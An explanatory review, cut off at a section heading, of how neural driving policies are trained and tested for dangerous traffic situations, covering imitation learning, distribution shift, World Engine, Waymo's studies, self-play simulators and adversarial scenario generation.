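# How learned driving policies are trained to avoid dangerous situations

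## What a driving policy is and why its data contain little danger

A driving policy is a neural network that uses data from a car's sensors to determine what the car does next. Most current policies output a short planned path, and engineers call these policies planners. They train them on large amounts of recorded or simulated driving, nearly all of it uneventful, so a policy gets very little practice in the situations its safety depends on. The obvious remedy is to include more dangerous situations in the training. Engineers are still working out whether this makes a policy drive safely and what else the training must include, and results so far are mixed.

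*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis. The policy receives images from eight cameras that cover the full circle around the car, a route command (straight, left or right), and the car's own path, speed and acceleration over the past four seconds. It must output the car's path for the next five seconds, as points a quarter of a second apart. A conventional controller turns such points into steering, throttle and braking, and a moment later the policy plans again. The literature calls the car that the policy controls the ego vehicle.

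Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a car from the next lane moves in 20 metres ahead of it at 22 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so the time to collision is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 seconds if neither car changes speed or lane. If the ego vehicle brakes at once, a gentle deceleration of 1.6 m/s² is enough to match speeds before contact. After one second of delay, the gap is 12 metres, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds and the ego vehicle must brake at 2.7 m/s². After two seconds, it must brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on a dry road.

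Time to collision misses some dangers. A car that follows three metres behind another at the same speed has no finite time to collision, and Xu and colleagues point out that the measure is hard to compute for a flock of birds.

### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains the policy to copy an expert, who may be a human driver or a program with perfect knowledge of a simulated scene. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as a function Π(C, S, O), where C is the route, S the car's position and speed, and O the camera images. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the absolute difference between its plan and the expert's, with one term for the shape of the path and one for progress along it. In the cut-in, the recorded driver released the accelerator and braked, and the loss is small if the plan slows in the same way.

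That loss has no term for the other cars, so a plan gets the same loss whether it drifts a metre left into a vehicle alongside or a metre right onto an empty shoulder.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy without an expert. The policy drives in a simulator, and a reward scores each run, called a rollout, with, for example, a large penalty for hitting another car and a small bonus for progress. Training then shifts the policy towards whatever scored better. However, somebody has to write the reward, and *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes these methods as notoriously unstable to tune and often subject to gaps between simulator and road. Much recent work therefore teaches ordinary driving by imitation first and adds a second stage, called post-training, for the hard cases.

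### How rare danger is

A safety-critical scenario is a short traffic situation in which a collision or a road departure is likely unless the ego vehicle responds well. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) write in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* that such interactions make up less than 0.03% of real-world driving time. The figure comes from Waymo's dataset, where it has a slightly different meaning.

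Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for "long-tail" scenarios, using hand-written rules and a language model, and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded roughly 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. This is a share of miles rather than time. The categories include construction detours and flooded roads as well as aggressive cut-ins, so the strictly dangerous share is probably lower, though the automated search may also have missed some dangerous scenarios. The 0.03% figure is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

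*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains mathematically why rarity matters so much even though a company can record more miles. Training moves the network's parameters along a gradient, the direction that improves the objective fastest. Nobody can compute the gradient over all possible driving, so the training program estimates it by averaging over a batch of samples. Suppose that a fraction p of all driving moments are critical and the rest are ordinary, and that the ordinary moments' effects on the parameters cancel out on average. All the useful direction then comes from the critical moments.

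The same true gradient can be estimated by averaging over all moments or by setting the ordinary moments to zero. If gradients are also assumed to be about as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones, the first estimate has at least 1/p times the variance of the second, which is a factor of about 3,300 when p is 0.0003. A random batch of 1,000 moments has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing no critical moment, in which case it adds only noise to what the policy learns about cut-ins.

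Liu and Feng summarise this as variance that can grow exponentially with rarity. That goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which fixes only a ratio that would also grow if the filtered estimate became less noisy. It is safer to say that as critical moments get rarer, their contribution to the average shrinks while ordinary moments add as much noise as before. The two assumptions also tend to hold at different stages of training. The policy stops learning from ordinary driving only once it has learned to handle it, whereas Liu and Feng expect gradients of similar size mainly at the start. They say that neither assumption is strictly necessary, which seems right, but the theorem is better at explaining why rare danger is hard to learn than at measuring how hard it is.

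The difficulty grows as the policy improves, because a safer car produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from. An earlier preprint of the argument, Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gives fatal events as the extreme case, with about one every 100 million miles at the level of human drivers. It adds that the critical set must include both crashes and near misses, because an accurate gradient needs the rewards for avoiding a crash as well as the penalties for crashing.

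### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose the recordings did contain plenty of cut-ins, and the drivers always braked within half a second. In a cut-in like the one above, every recorded car closer than 16 metres would already be slowing down. A policy that waits a full second before braking would be 12 metres behind the other car and still closing at 8 metres per second, a state that is missing from its training data. Its next plan is likely to be worse, and to lead to a state even less like the recordings. This problem is called distribution shift. The policy is trained on states that the expert visited, but on the road its own actions determine which states come next.

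*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits. If it stayed on those states, it would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. But a mistake at any step can lead the policy to states where it errs at every remaining step, up to T of them, so the expected total can reach T × Tε = T²ε. With ten decisions a second for ten seconds and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected count rises from 0.1 to as much as 10. This is the worst case, but some problems reach it. Growth is roughly linear again if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps and the policy trains on states it has reached itself. The paper's method, DAgger, has an expert label those states.

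Steering and braking vary continuously, and in the worst case errors grow faster with continuous actions than with discrete ones. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run even in a stable system, though expert data with good coverage avoid the problem. With discrete actions, errors grow at most quadratically, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

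Because of this shift, a policy can do very well on recorded data but drive badly. An open-loop test compares the policy's planned path with a recording, without executing the plan. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, in simulation or on the road, so its errors affect the situations it faces next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low error on recorded data necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

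*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between single plans and closed-loop driving on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that simulates a single four-second plan from a recorded frame, the plans of four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of turns. In closed loop, six leading models passed only 36% on average, even under a more lenient rule. The shift was directly visible in one of these six models. Inside the junction, its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from recorded positions, compared with 12% when it started from positions it had driven itself into.

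This is good evidence for distribution shift but weaker evidence about danger, because only about one in ten failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle. Errors also don't always compound. On straight roads, most of the same models corrected small drifts and kept driving.

Zhong and colleagues ran SimLingo, a camera-based policy, on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. They found that it reached much lower times to collision than its training data contain. Of the 68 failures they analysed, 53 involved a collision. The expert whose driving SimLingo copied had seldom come so close to a collision, and so had left no example of how to recover.

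### Misleading cues

Imitation can also fail in states that the data cover well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network whose camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the braking always go together, so the network can learn to predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car does not brake because the network is relying on the light. Testing on new recordings will not reveal this fault, known as causal confusion, because the light and the braking go together there too.

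De Haan and colleagues also reproduce an earlier result from a photorealistic driving game. Giving a policy the history of its own path improved its predictions on recordings it had not trained on. But when the policy drove, the distance it covered fell from 269 to 145, and its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision averages have wide margins of error and would prove little alone, but every other driving measure also got worse.

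In practice, the car's own motion is the most important cue. Driving is smooth, so the car's recent motion is a very good predictor of the driver's next action. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the best-known symptom, the inertia problem. Low speed goes with no acceleration in the data, so a car that has stopped tends to stay stopped. Relying on the car's own motion is more dangerous at speed, and *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) warns that a model "driving by inertia" is prone to a fatal path when an obstacle suddenly appears. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports that a baseline planner's planning error rose sharply when its speed reading was removed.

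*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same place, so the planner had the road layout and its own motion but no view of the vehicles around it. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. In most of the cases the paper examined where the planner stopped correctly at a red light or crosswalk, the car was already slowing when the test began. A cut-in offers no such clue, because the car holds a steady speed until the other vehicle moves over, and its past motion predicts that it will continue at that speed.

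Planners respond at least partly to real causes. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted road users one at a time from a trained planner's internal representation and measured how far the plan moved. On average, deleting a road user that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as deleting one that could not. But in individual frames, deleting the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as deleting a real cause did.

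### Watching danger and acting in it

"Exposure to danger" can therefore mean two things. The policy can learn from a recording of what a driver did in a cut-in, or it can act in a simulated cut-in, brake late, and be penalized for the crash. A recording shows a sound response, but only in situations that a competent driver got into. Acting takes the policy into bad situations of its own making, but a crash does not show what it should have done. Acting also makes misleading cues fail. For example, the policy cannot rely on its own brake light as a signal to brake, because the light stays off until it brakes.

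An experiment outside driving suggests that networks learn less by watching than by acting, even when the data are identical. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports on pairs of networks with the same design, trained on Atari games and simple control tasks. In each pair, one network chose the actions and the other learned from the same experience without acting. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active one. Games are very different from traffic, and these networks learned from rewards rather than by imitation, so the size of the effect in a car is unknown.

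The policy also needs two abilities, and training can easily produce one without the other. It must handle the dangerous scene, which in the cut-in means braking in time. And it must rule out unsafe actions that are still possible in that scene, such as swerving into an occupied lane.

Failure to notice danger explains little of why driving policies cope badly with it. Seyam and colleagues tested two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages imminent collisions. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of runs and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. DiffusionDrive's perception had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions.

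Good examples of braking may not improve the second ability, because a recording of a driver who brakes in lane does not show what would have happened if the driver had swerved. Closeness to the driver's path is also a poor measure of this ability. For the Waymo dataset, Xu and colleagues had people rate three candidate paths per scene, including poor ones, and scored each planner by the rating of the path nearest its own. One entry on the public leaderboard had one of the smallest average distances from the recorded path but a lower rating than most other entries.

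## Deciding what kind of exposure to give

The easiest way to expose a policy to more danger is to pick the dangerous scenes out of existing recordings and train on them again. The most direct test suggests this does very little on its own. In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one driving policy further in six different ways and ran every version on the same 288 difficult scenes. Imitating the human driver in scenes of this kind raised the share of test scenes the policy got through safely from 73.7% to 74.5%. Practising in simulated variations of them, with a reward for good driving, raised it to 88.9%.

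### The four stages of World Engine

The base policy was trained by imitation on about 50,000 scenes in nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving. It receives images from eight cameras and picks its path from a fixed list of candidates.

The first stage finds the policy's failures. The researchers had the policy plan a path through each of its training scenes, then moved the car along that path while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. This check takes little compute because it needs only bounding boxes and a map. In 5,340 scenes, about one in ten, the car hit something or left the road. "Rare" in this study therefore means hard for this policy. A human driver had presumably got through nearly all of these scenes without trouble.

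The next step is to reconstruct the scene, because a policy that drives from camera images can only practise if the simulator can render what the cameras would have recorded had the car driven differently. World Engine uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered pictures match the recorded ones. Each vehicle has its own set of blobs, separate from the road and buildings, so the simulator can move or remove the vehicle and render the result from any camera position. The images get worse as the simulated car strays from the recorded route.

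The third stage varies the traffic by using a second network, the behaviour world model, to generate new paths for the surrounding road users. It can shift their destinations by up to a metre, which gives near-copies of the original scene. It can also send a nearby vehicle to almost the same destination as the ego vehicle, which tends to produce a cut-in.

The last stage is reinforcement post-training in these scenes. The reward is zero if the policy hits another road user or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on progress, time to collision and comfort. The researchers kept mainly the frames in which the policy failed or nearly failed, mixed them with ordinary recordings, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the base policy. The generated set contained 31,508 frames. Post-training took 11 hours, compared with 179 for training the base policy.

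### What separates the seven versions

The 288 test scenes come from recordings the policy had not trained on. Each scene lasts four seconds, and the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple set of rules for keeping speed and distance in a lane. A run succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road. Ego progress measures how far the car gets along its route relative to the human driver, on a scale up to 100. The combined score also includes time to collision and comfort.

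| Training added to the base policy | Closed-loop success (%) | Ego progress | Combined closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66 | 46.71 | 60.98 | 47.14 |
| Imitation of rare logs | 74.51 | 47.59 | 61.87 | 52.55 |
| Post-training on common logs | 69.63 | 51.02 | 60.21 | 49.36 |
| Post-training on rare logs | 73.35 | 51.86 | 62.78 | 59.20 |
| Post-training on synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20 | 32.49 | 63.22 | 62.69 |
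| Post-training on interactive rollouts, without the behaviour world model | 77.96 | 56.74 | 67.33 | 61.88 |
| Full method | 88.89 | 47.66 | 70.12 | 59.83 |

With 288 scenes, chance alone could easily move a success rate by two or three points, and the paper gives only one figure for each version. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one version is better than another.

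Of the two versions trained on rare logs, one copied the human driver and the other received a reward for its plans. Both became better at planning from a recorded frame, and the rewarded version improved much more (from 47 to 59 on the open-loop score). Yet closed-loop success changed by less than one point, or three scenes, in both versions. Distribution shift is the likely reason, since a policy trained on logs never has to continue from where its own last plan led.

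The training method is the same for common and rare logs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the choice of scenes. After training on common logs, the policy made more progress than before but succeeded less often, at 69.6%. The drop of about 12 scenes could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that more reward-based training on ordinary driving helps in the hard scenes.

In the most instructive case, replays, the policy trained on simulated versions of the rare scenes, but the replayed behaviour did not respond to the policy's driving. Success jumped to 87.2%, almost as high as with the full method. But ego progress fell by nearly a third, and this was the only version that got worse at planning in common scenes (from 85.6 to 82.6). The policy had apparently learned to be overly cautious. That works well in a four-second test, because a car that brakes whenever it is in doubt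 will seldom hit anything, and the vehicles behind it follow a rule to keep their distance. Judged by collision figures alone, replays would therefore have seemed sufficient.

Interactive rollouts without the behaviour world model had nearly the opposite effect, giving the highest progress of any version but raising success only to 78.0%. Adding varied traffic raised success by another 10.9 points but lowered progress by 9 points, so some of that gain may also come from caution. Still, the full method succeeded 15 points more often than the base policy while making slightly more progress, and no other version came close to that combination.

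None of the versions in the table imitated a good driver from states the policy had reached itself, so the results cannot separate the benefit of interaction from the benefit of the reward.

### A test in the study's own simulator

Li and colleagues trained and tested the policy in a simulator they built themselves. This is less of a problem for comparing versions than for judging how safe any of them is, because all seven faced the same scenes, traffic rules and scoring. The test scenes were chosen because baseline policies tend to fail in them, so almost any change to a policy might fix a few by luck. It is reassuring that the controls, which trained on logs, did not gain in this way.

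The test used rendered images, which favoured the simulator-trained versions. They had trained on such images, flaws included, while the log-trained versions had presumably trained only on real photographs. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect familiarity with the renderer. That familiarity cannot explain the gain from varied traffic, because all the policies in that comparison had trained on rendered images.

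The success rate itself means little outside the simulator. It is measured over four seconds of driving, in scenes selected for difficulty and among vehicles that mostly keep to their lanes, so it cannot be converted into crashes per kilometre.

The same caution applies to the study's claim about data. The researchers trained base policies on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes and found that performance kept improving in common scenes but levelled off in rare ones. A policy trained on 50,000 scenes and then post-trained with World Engine beat one that had imitated all 103,000. That result was measured, but the researchers had to extend the curve to estimate how much ordinary data would match the full gain. The paper gives about 10 times as much in its text and about 14 times in a figure caption, and the project page uses the higher number. Both estimates imply at least 500,000 scenes, about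 five times the largest set used in training, and because the curve is flattening, a small change in its shape would change the estimate a lot. It seems safest to say that post-training was worth more than doubling the data.

### Huawei's simulations and road test

Huawei used the same method in its driver-assistance system, whose base policy had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. Post-training used one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. Huawei then tested the policy in its own closed-loop simulation, on the computer that the production car uses.

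Collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenarios, the largest reduction reported. In 1,206 other rare scenarios, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1% and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. These percentages don't show how many collisions there were, since a fall from 22 to 12 would be 45.5%, and so would a fall from 110 to 60. In the cut-in tests, events with a short time to collision fell by only 13.4%, so the new policy seems to have become much better at escaping close encounters but only a little better at avoiding them.

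Collisions with moving objects also fell by 13.2% across 10,986 common scenarios. Li and colleagues present this as a sign that practice in hard scenes improves everyday driving. That may be right, but they compared the post-trained policy with the base policy, and most of the clips in the additional training were ordinary. Those clips could also explain the improvement. A fair test would need a third policy with the same amount of extra training but no generated scenes.

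In road tests, the post-trained policy drove about 200 km in Shanghai, over three runs by day and night, without the safety driver taking over. The base policy needed one intervention. It tried to accelerate after a car in the next lane had begun to merge, and the other driver had to abandon the manoeuvre. The post-trained policy later slowed smoothly for a similar cut-in. These results are encouraging evidence that behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real car, but the distance is far too short to compare the two policies' intervention rates.

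World Engine can find only the kinds of failure that already occur in the logs. Repeating the whole cycle also tended to destabilise the smaller nuPlan policy. The researchers suspect that its network, with 58 million parameters, was too small to absorb more corrections.

### Hard examples and rewards at Waymo

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo (2022) trained a model to predict how difficult a recorded scene would be. They re-ran recorded driving with a Waymo planner in control, and people labelled about 5,600 segments as ending in a collision or near miss and 80,000 as harmless. The model learned from these labels to score new segments. A driving policy trained on only the hardest tenth of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it.

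Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, then combined this selection with a reward. Their data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, in ten-second segments. Their policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)],

where the first term is the reward R that it collects when it drives in simulation, with later rewards discounted by γ, and the second is the probability that it gives to the human driver's recorded actions. The weight λ sets the balance. In familiar states both terms guide the policy. In states that no human driver reached, only the reward does. The reward is very simple: it is negative when the car comes within a metre of another road user or of the road edge, and more so the closer it gets.

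The study also included closed-loop imitation, which uses no safety reward. The policy drives in the simulator, and training pushes its whole run to resemble human driving. The table gives the percentage of runs in the hardest 1% of test scenes that ended in a collision or road departure.

| Training scenes | Imitation of recordings | Closed-loop imitation | Reward only | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
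| All | 9.74 | 7.28 | 5.29 | 3.72 |
| Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 4.21 | 4.33 | 2.59 |
| Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 3.61 |

These results partly answer what World Engine left open. Acting helped even without a reward, and adding the reward to imitation helped more. The "38% fewer failures" in Lu and colleagues' abstract is the drop from 4.21 to 2.59.

Training on the hardest tenth of Waymo's segments helped every method, and it cut the failure rate of plain imitation by two-fifths. This seems to conflict with World Engine, where imitating rare logs changed almost nothing. One possible explanation is scale, since Waymo used 400,000 segments and World Engine used 5,340 scenes. Waymo's policy also trained only on hard segments, while World Engine added its rare scenes briefly at the end of training. In addition, Waymo's policy received the positions of other road users directly, so it did not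 have to learn to recognize danger in camera images. Together, the results suggest that recordings of dangerous scenes can help imitation if there are a great many of them, but that a few thousand may not be enough.

Selecting training data too narrowly can also hurt performance. Plain imitation got worse when it trained on only the hardest 1% of the data instead of all of it, and its failure rate on the full range of test scenes rose from 4.35% to 6.85%. The combined method handled the narrower data better, though its progress became erratic.

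The reward helped only in difficult scenes. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method (2.45% against 2.81%, when both had trained on the hardest tenth of scenes) and covered 97% of the human driver's distance, compared with 88%. Here too, some of the added safety came with slower driving. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy noticeably less safe, but a large one did harm.

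In Waymo's simulator, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so a policy that slowed down more than the human had could be hit from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that 15 were collisions of this sort, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Such a simulator can teach a policy that braking is dangerous even when a real driver behind it would have slowed down too. World Engine's interactive traffic addresses this weakness.

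### Meeting danger through self-play

All these methods start from recordings of human driving, but self-play doesn't use any. Every vehicle in the simulator runs a copy of the same policy. All the copies drive terribly at first, and their mistakes create the dangerous situations.

The largest published example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train a policy on about 9,500 years of driving (1.6 billion km) in under ten days on eight graphics processors (GPUs) (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They scripted no dangerous scenarios. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, each trying to reach its own destination.

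Such a population might otherwise settle into cautious driving and stop producing dangerous situations. The researchers prevented this by giving each driver a different reward. The penalty for a collision ranged from almost zero to a high value, so some drivers were cautious and others had little incentive to avoid crashing. Each driver had access to its own settings but not those of the others. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The policy did not learn from the experience of these faulty drivers, but it had to drive among them.

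As the policy improved, most of its experience became uneventful, the problem Liu and Feng described. GIGAFLOW therefore filters the experience it trains on. For every moment, a second network predicts how well the run will turn out, and the "advantage" measures how much better or worse the chosen action proved to be than that prediction. GIGAFLOW discards moments whose advantage is close to zero, about 80% of the total, which more than doubled the training speed. In a smaller experiment, a policy trained without the filter also performed worse, failing to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

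The finished policy had never trained on human driving, yet it beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks, two of which start from recorded traffic. On the one that uses Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others involved rule-based vehicles that drove into it or scenes that began with two road users already overlapping.

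In a separate long test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 km, but the two numbers are hardly comparable. All the other drivers in the test were the same policy set to maximum safety, and the researchers had removed much of the random disturbance. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, without cameras. The researchers say that claims about real roads would need further work.

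Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach for a real city, training two much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. These scored about 30 out of 100 on the standard CARLA test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The better of the two hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's policy, but self-play did not teach it to follow rules that the reward did not fully capture. For example, the penalty for running a red light applied when the car crossed a line in its own lane, and the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to drive around that line.

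The policy had not learned priority at junctions. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the two never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one case. Copies of one policy can settle such encounters in any way that avoids a crash, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to give way. Sisask and colleagues list too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the policy's main faults. GIGAFLOW's inattentive drivers were meant to prevent this reliance, and they may partly explain its better results, as may its far greater scale.

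*SPACeR* (2025) also names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would. Even a very small amount of human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play on different numbers of maps and tested them among rule-based vehicles. With 100 maps, 28.9% of runs ended in an at-fault collision, and adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%. Adding more maps had a larger effect. Without any human data, the rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 3.2% with 10,000, and did not improve further with 50,000.

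The amount of computation needed explains much of the choice between self-play and a method like World Engine. GIGAFLOW runs 360,000 times faster than real time because it treats vehicles as boxes, so it can run until dangerous situations arise. World Engine has to render camera images and run a large network on them. Eight GPUs take about 25 minutes to run its 288 four-second test scenes, which is slower than real time. A policy that drives from cameras can therefore practise only a limited number of scenes, so its developers have to choose them well.

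## Producing dangerous scenarios that can be survived

A training scenario must be dangerous but solvable, meaning that at least one feasible action avoids the collision. Recorded traffic contains few such scenarios, and a program that generates them by steering other cars into the ego vehicle can easily produce crashes that no driver could avoid. In 2026 several groups trained policies on generated scenarios, and their results suggest that the number of crashes a generator produces is a poor guide to how useful it is for training.

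### Where the scenarios come from

Developers have five main sources, which they often combine.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined logs | Very high per dangerous scene | Highest | Only what the recording cars met |
| Scripted hazards | An engineer's time for each template | Depends on the script | Precise, but only hazards that somebody thought of |
| Perturbed logs | From well under a second to minutes of computing per scene | Good if the change is small | Limited by which vehicles were nearby |
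| Adversaries optimised to cause a crash | Many simulated runs to train the attacker | Often poor without constraints | Concentrated on the policy's weak points |
| Generative models | A large model to train and run | Convincing images, but motion is harder to verify | Widest, including events that no car has recorded |

Many logs contain little that could develop into a hazard. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, examined the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. The ego vehicle never moves in 20% of the recordings, and no other road user is within ten metres at the start in 30%.

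This also limits perturbation, because a program can only change the path of a car already in the scene. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, found that CAT, a well-known method of this kind, could turn only 8.9% of logs into crash scenes. Their own generator, COSTER, inserts a new vehicle and succeeded with 74.1% of logs. Wu and colleagues also insert a vehicle, but choose only its starting point and destination, leaving the driving to an ordinary traffic model. The time to collision then fell below three seconds in 5.6% of runs, compared with 1.3% for logged scenes.

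Scripted scenarios give engineers the most control. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) uses SafeBench, a benchmark that places each of eight standard situations, such as a driver running a red light, on ten fixed routes. Anyone can repeat such a test exactly, but someone has to write every new hazard by hand.

Companies now promote generative models as a way to simulate events too rare to record. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an encounter with an elephant. Engineers can control it by specifying how the ego vehicle drives, by placing road users and setting traffic lights, or by describing the scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo reports that the model's images stay consistent when the simulated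 car leaves the recorded route, whereas a reconstruction made from logs breaks down. A variant that needs less compute handles longer runs.

NVIDIA similarly describes text prompts that change the weather or add obstacles, for both training and testing. Waymo says its simulations prepare its driving software and set a tougher safety benchmark, but it gives no figures on how they changed the driving. A prompt can put an elephant on the road, but the more precise layout controls probably matter more for training, because whether a car can survive the encounter depends on metres and tenths of a second.

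### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training treats the search for dangerous scenes as a game between the driving policy π and the surrounding traffic f:

max over π of [ min over f in F of J(π, f) ].

Here J is the policy's expected total reward in that traffic. The inner problem finds the traffic in which the current policy does worst, and the outer problem improves the policy against it. The set F contains only realistic traffic. Without that limit, the inner problem would choose traffic that is physically impossible.

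Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, made this practical for driving on recorded scenes. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training, and its reward is progress towards the destination minus a penalty for a collision. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a recorded scene and retrieves the policy's most recent runs through it.
2. A motion-forecasting network, trained on ordinary traffic, proposes several paths for one opposing vehicle and gives each a probability.
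3. The program compares every proposed path with every stored run and checks whether the two vehicles' outlines overlap. An early overlap counts for more than a late one, because forecasts become less certain with time.
4. It multiplies each path's probability by its average overlap score, weighted by how likely each stored run is, and selects the path with the highest product.
5. The policy drives the scene with the opponent on that path, learns from the reward, and adds the new run to the store.

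Suppose the forecaster assigns a probability of 0.30 to a careless merge that hits the ego vehicle in two of five equally likely runs, and 0.05 to a violent swerve that hits it in all five. If the timing is the same, the merge scores 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the swerve scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so CAT selects the merge. Weighting by the forecast probability makes CAT less likely to select implausible attacks, without any hand-written rule about plausible driving.

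The method is fast because the third step uses only geometry. Zhang and colleagues note that STRIVE, an earlier generator, takes minutes per scene. At two minutes per scene, generating a million scenes would take almost four years on one machine.

As a trade-off, CAT only approximates a solution to the inner problem. It picks the worst of a limited number of paths, judged against runs the policy has already completed, and the opponent then follows that path whatever the policy does. More importantly, the score does not depend on whether the ego vehicle could have escaped.

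### Why an unavoidable crash teaches nothing

Many reinforcement learning methods make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and V is the average over the actions that the policy might take there. Take the cut-in from the start, in which the other car moves in 20 metres ahead and is 8 m/s slower. If prompt braking costs nothing, carrying on costs 100 points for a crash, and the policy does each half the time, the average is −50. Braking has an advantage of +50 and carrying on −50, so training shifts the policy towards braking.

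If the car moves in only 3 metres ahead and the next lane is occupied, matching speeds would take a deceleration of 10.7 m/s², more than the tyres can deliver. Braking, steering and carrying on all score −100, so the average is −100 and every advantage is zero. Methods that follow the slope of Q across actions also fail, because Q is flat. In practice the estimates are noisy, so such scenes also push the policy in random directions. The policy could still learn something from them if the reward distinguished a gentle impact from a severe one, but a single fixed penalty removes that difference.

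Even if a car can't avoid a crash once an encounter begins, decisions made well before it may still matter. A car that crawls along or never enters the junction may avoid the encounter altogether, so the policy can learn only to keep away from other traffic. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that this makes policies overly conservative.

The mechanism is plausible, but their own experiment does not show it clearly. A policy trained against CAT's unfiltered attacks completed slightly more of its routes than one trained on unaltered logs (75.7% against 73.7%). However, only about 4% of the attacks in their data were unsolvable, and a generator that produced a much larger share might have a different effect.

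Near misses are useful for training because somebody survived them, so an escape must exist. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. The announcement omits how the team measured safety, so the 90% is hard to compare with other results. Henry Liu, one of the two researchers behind the "curse of rarity" argument, adds that near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing, which is a strong practical reason to use them.

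### AlignADV: attacks that an expert survives

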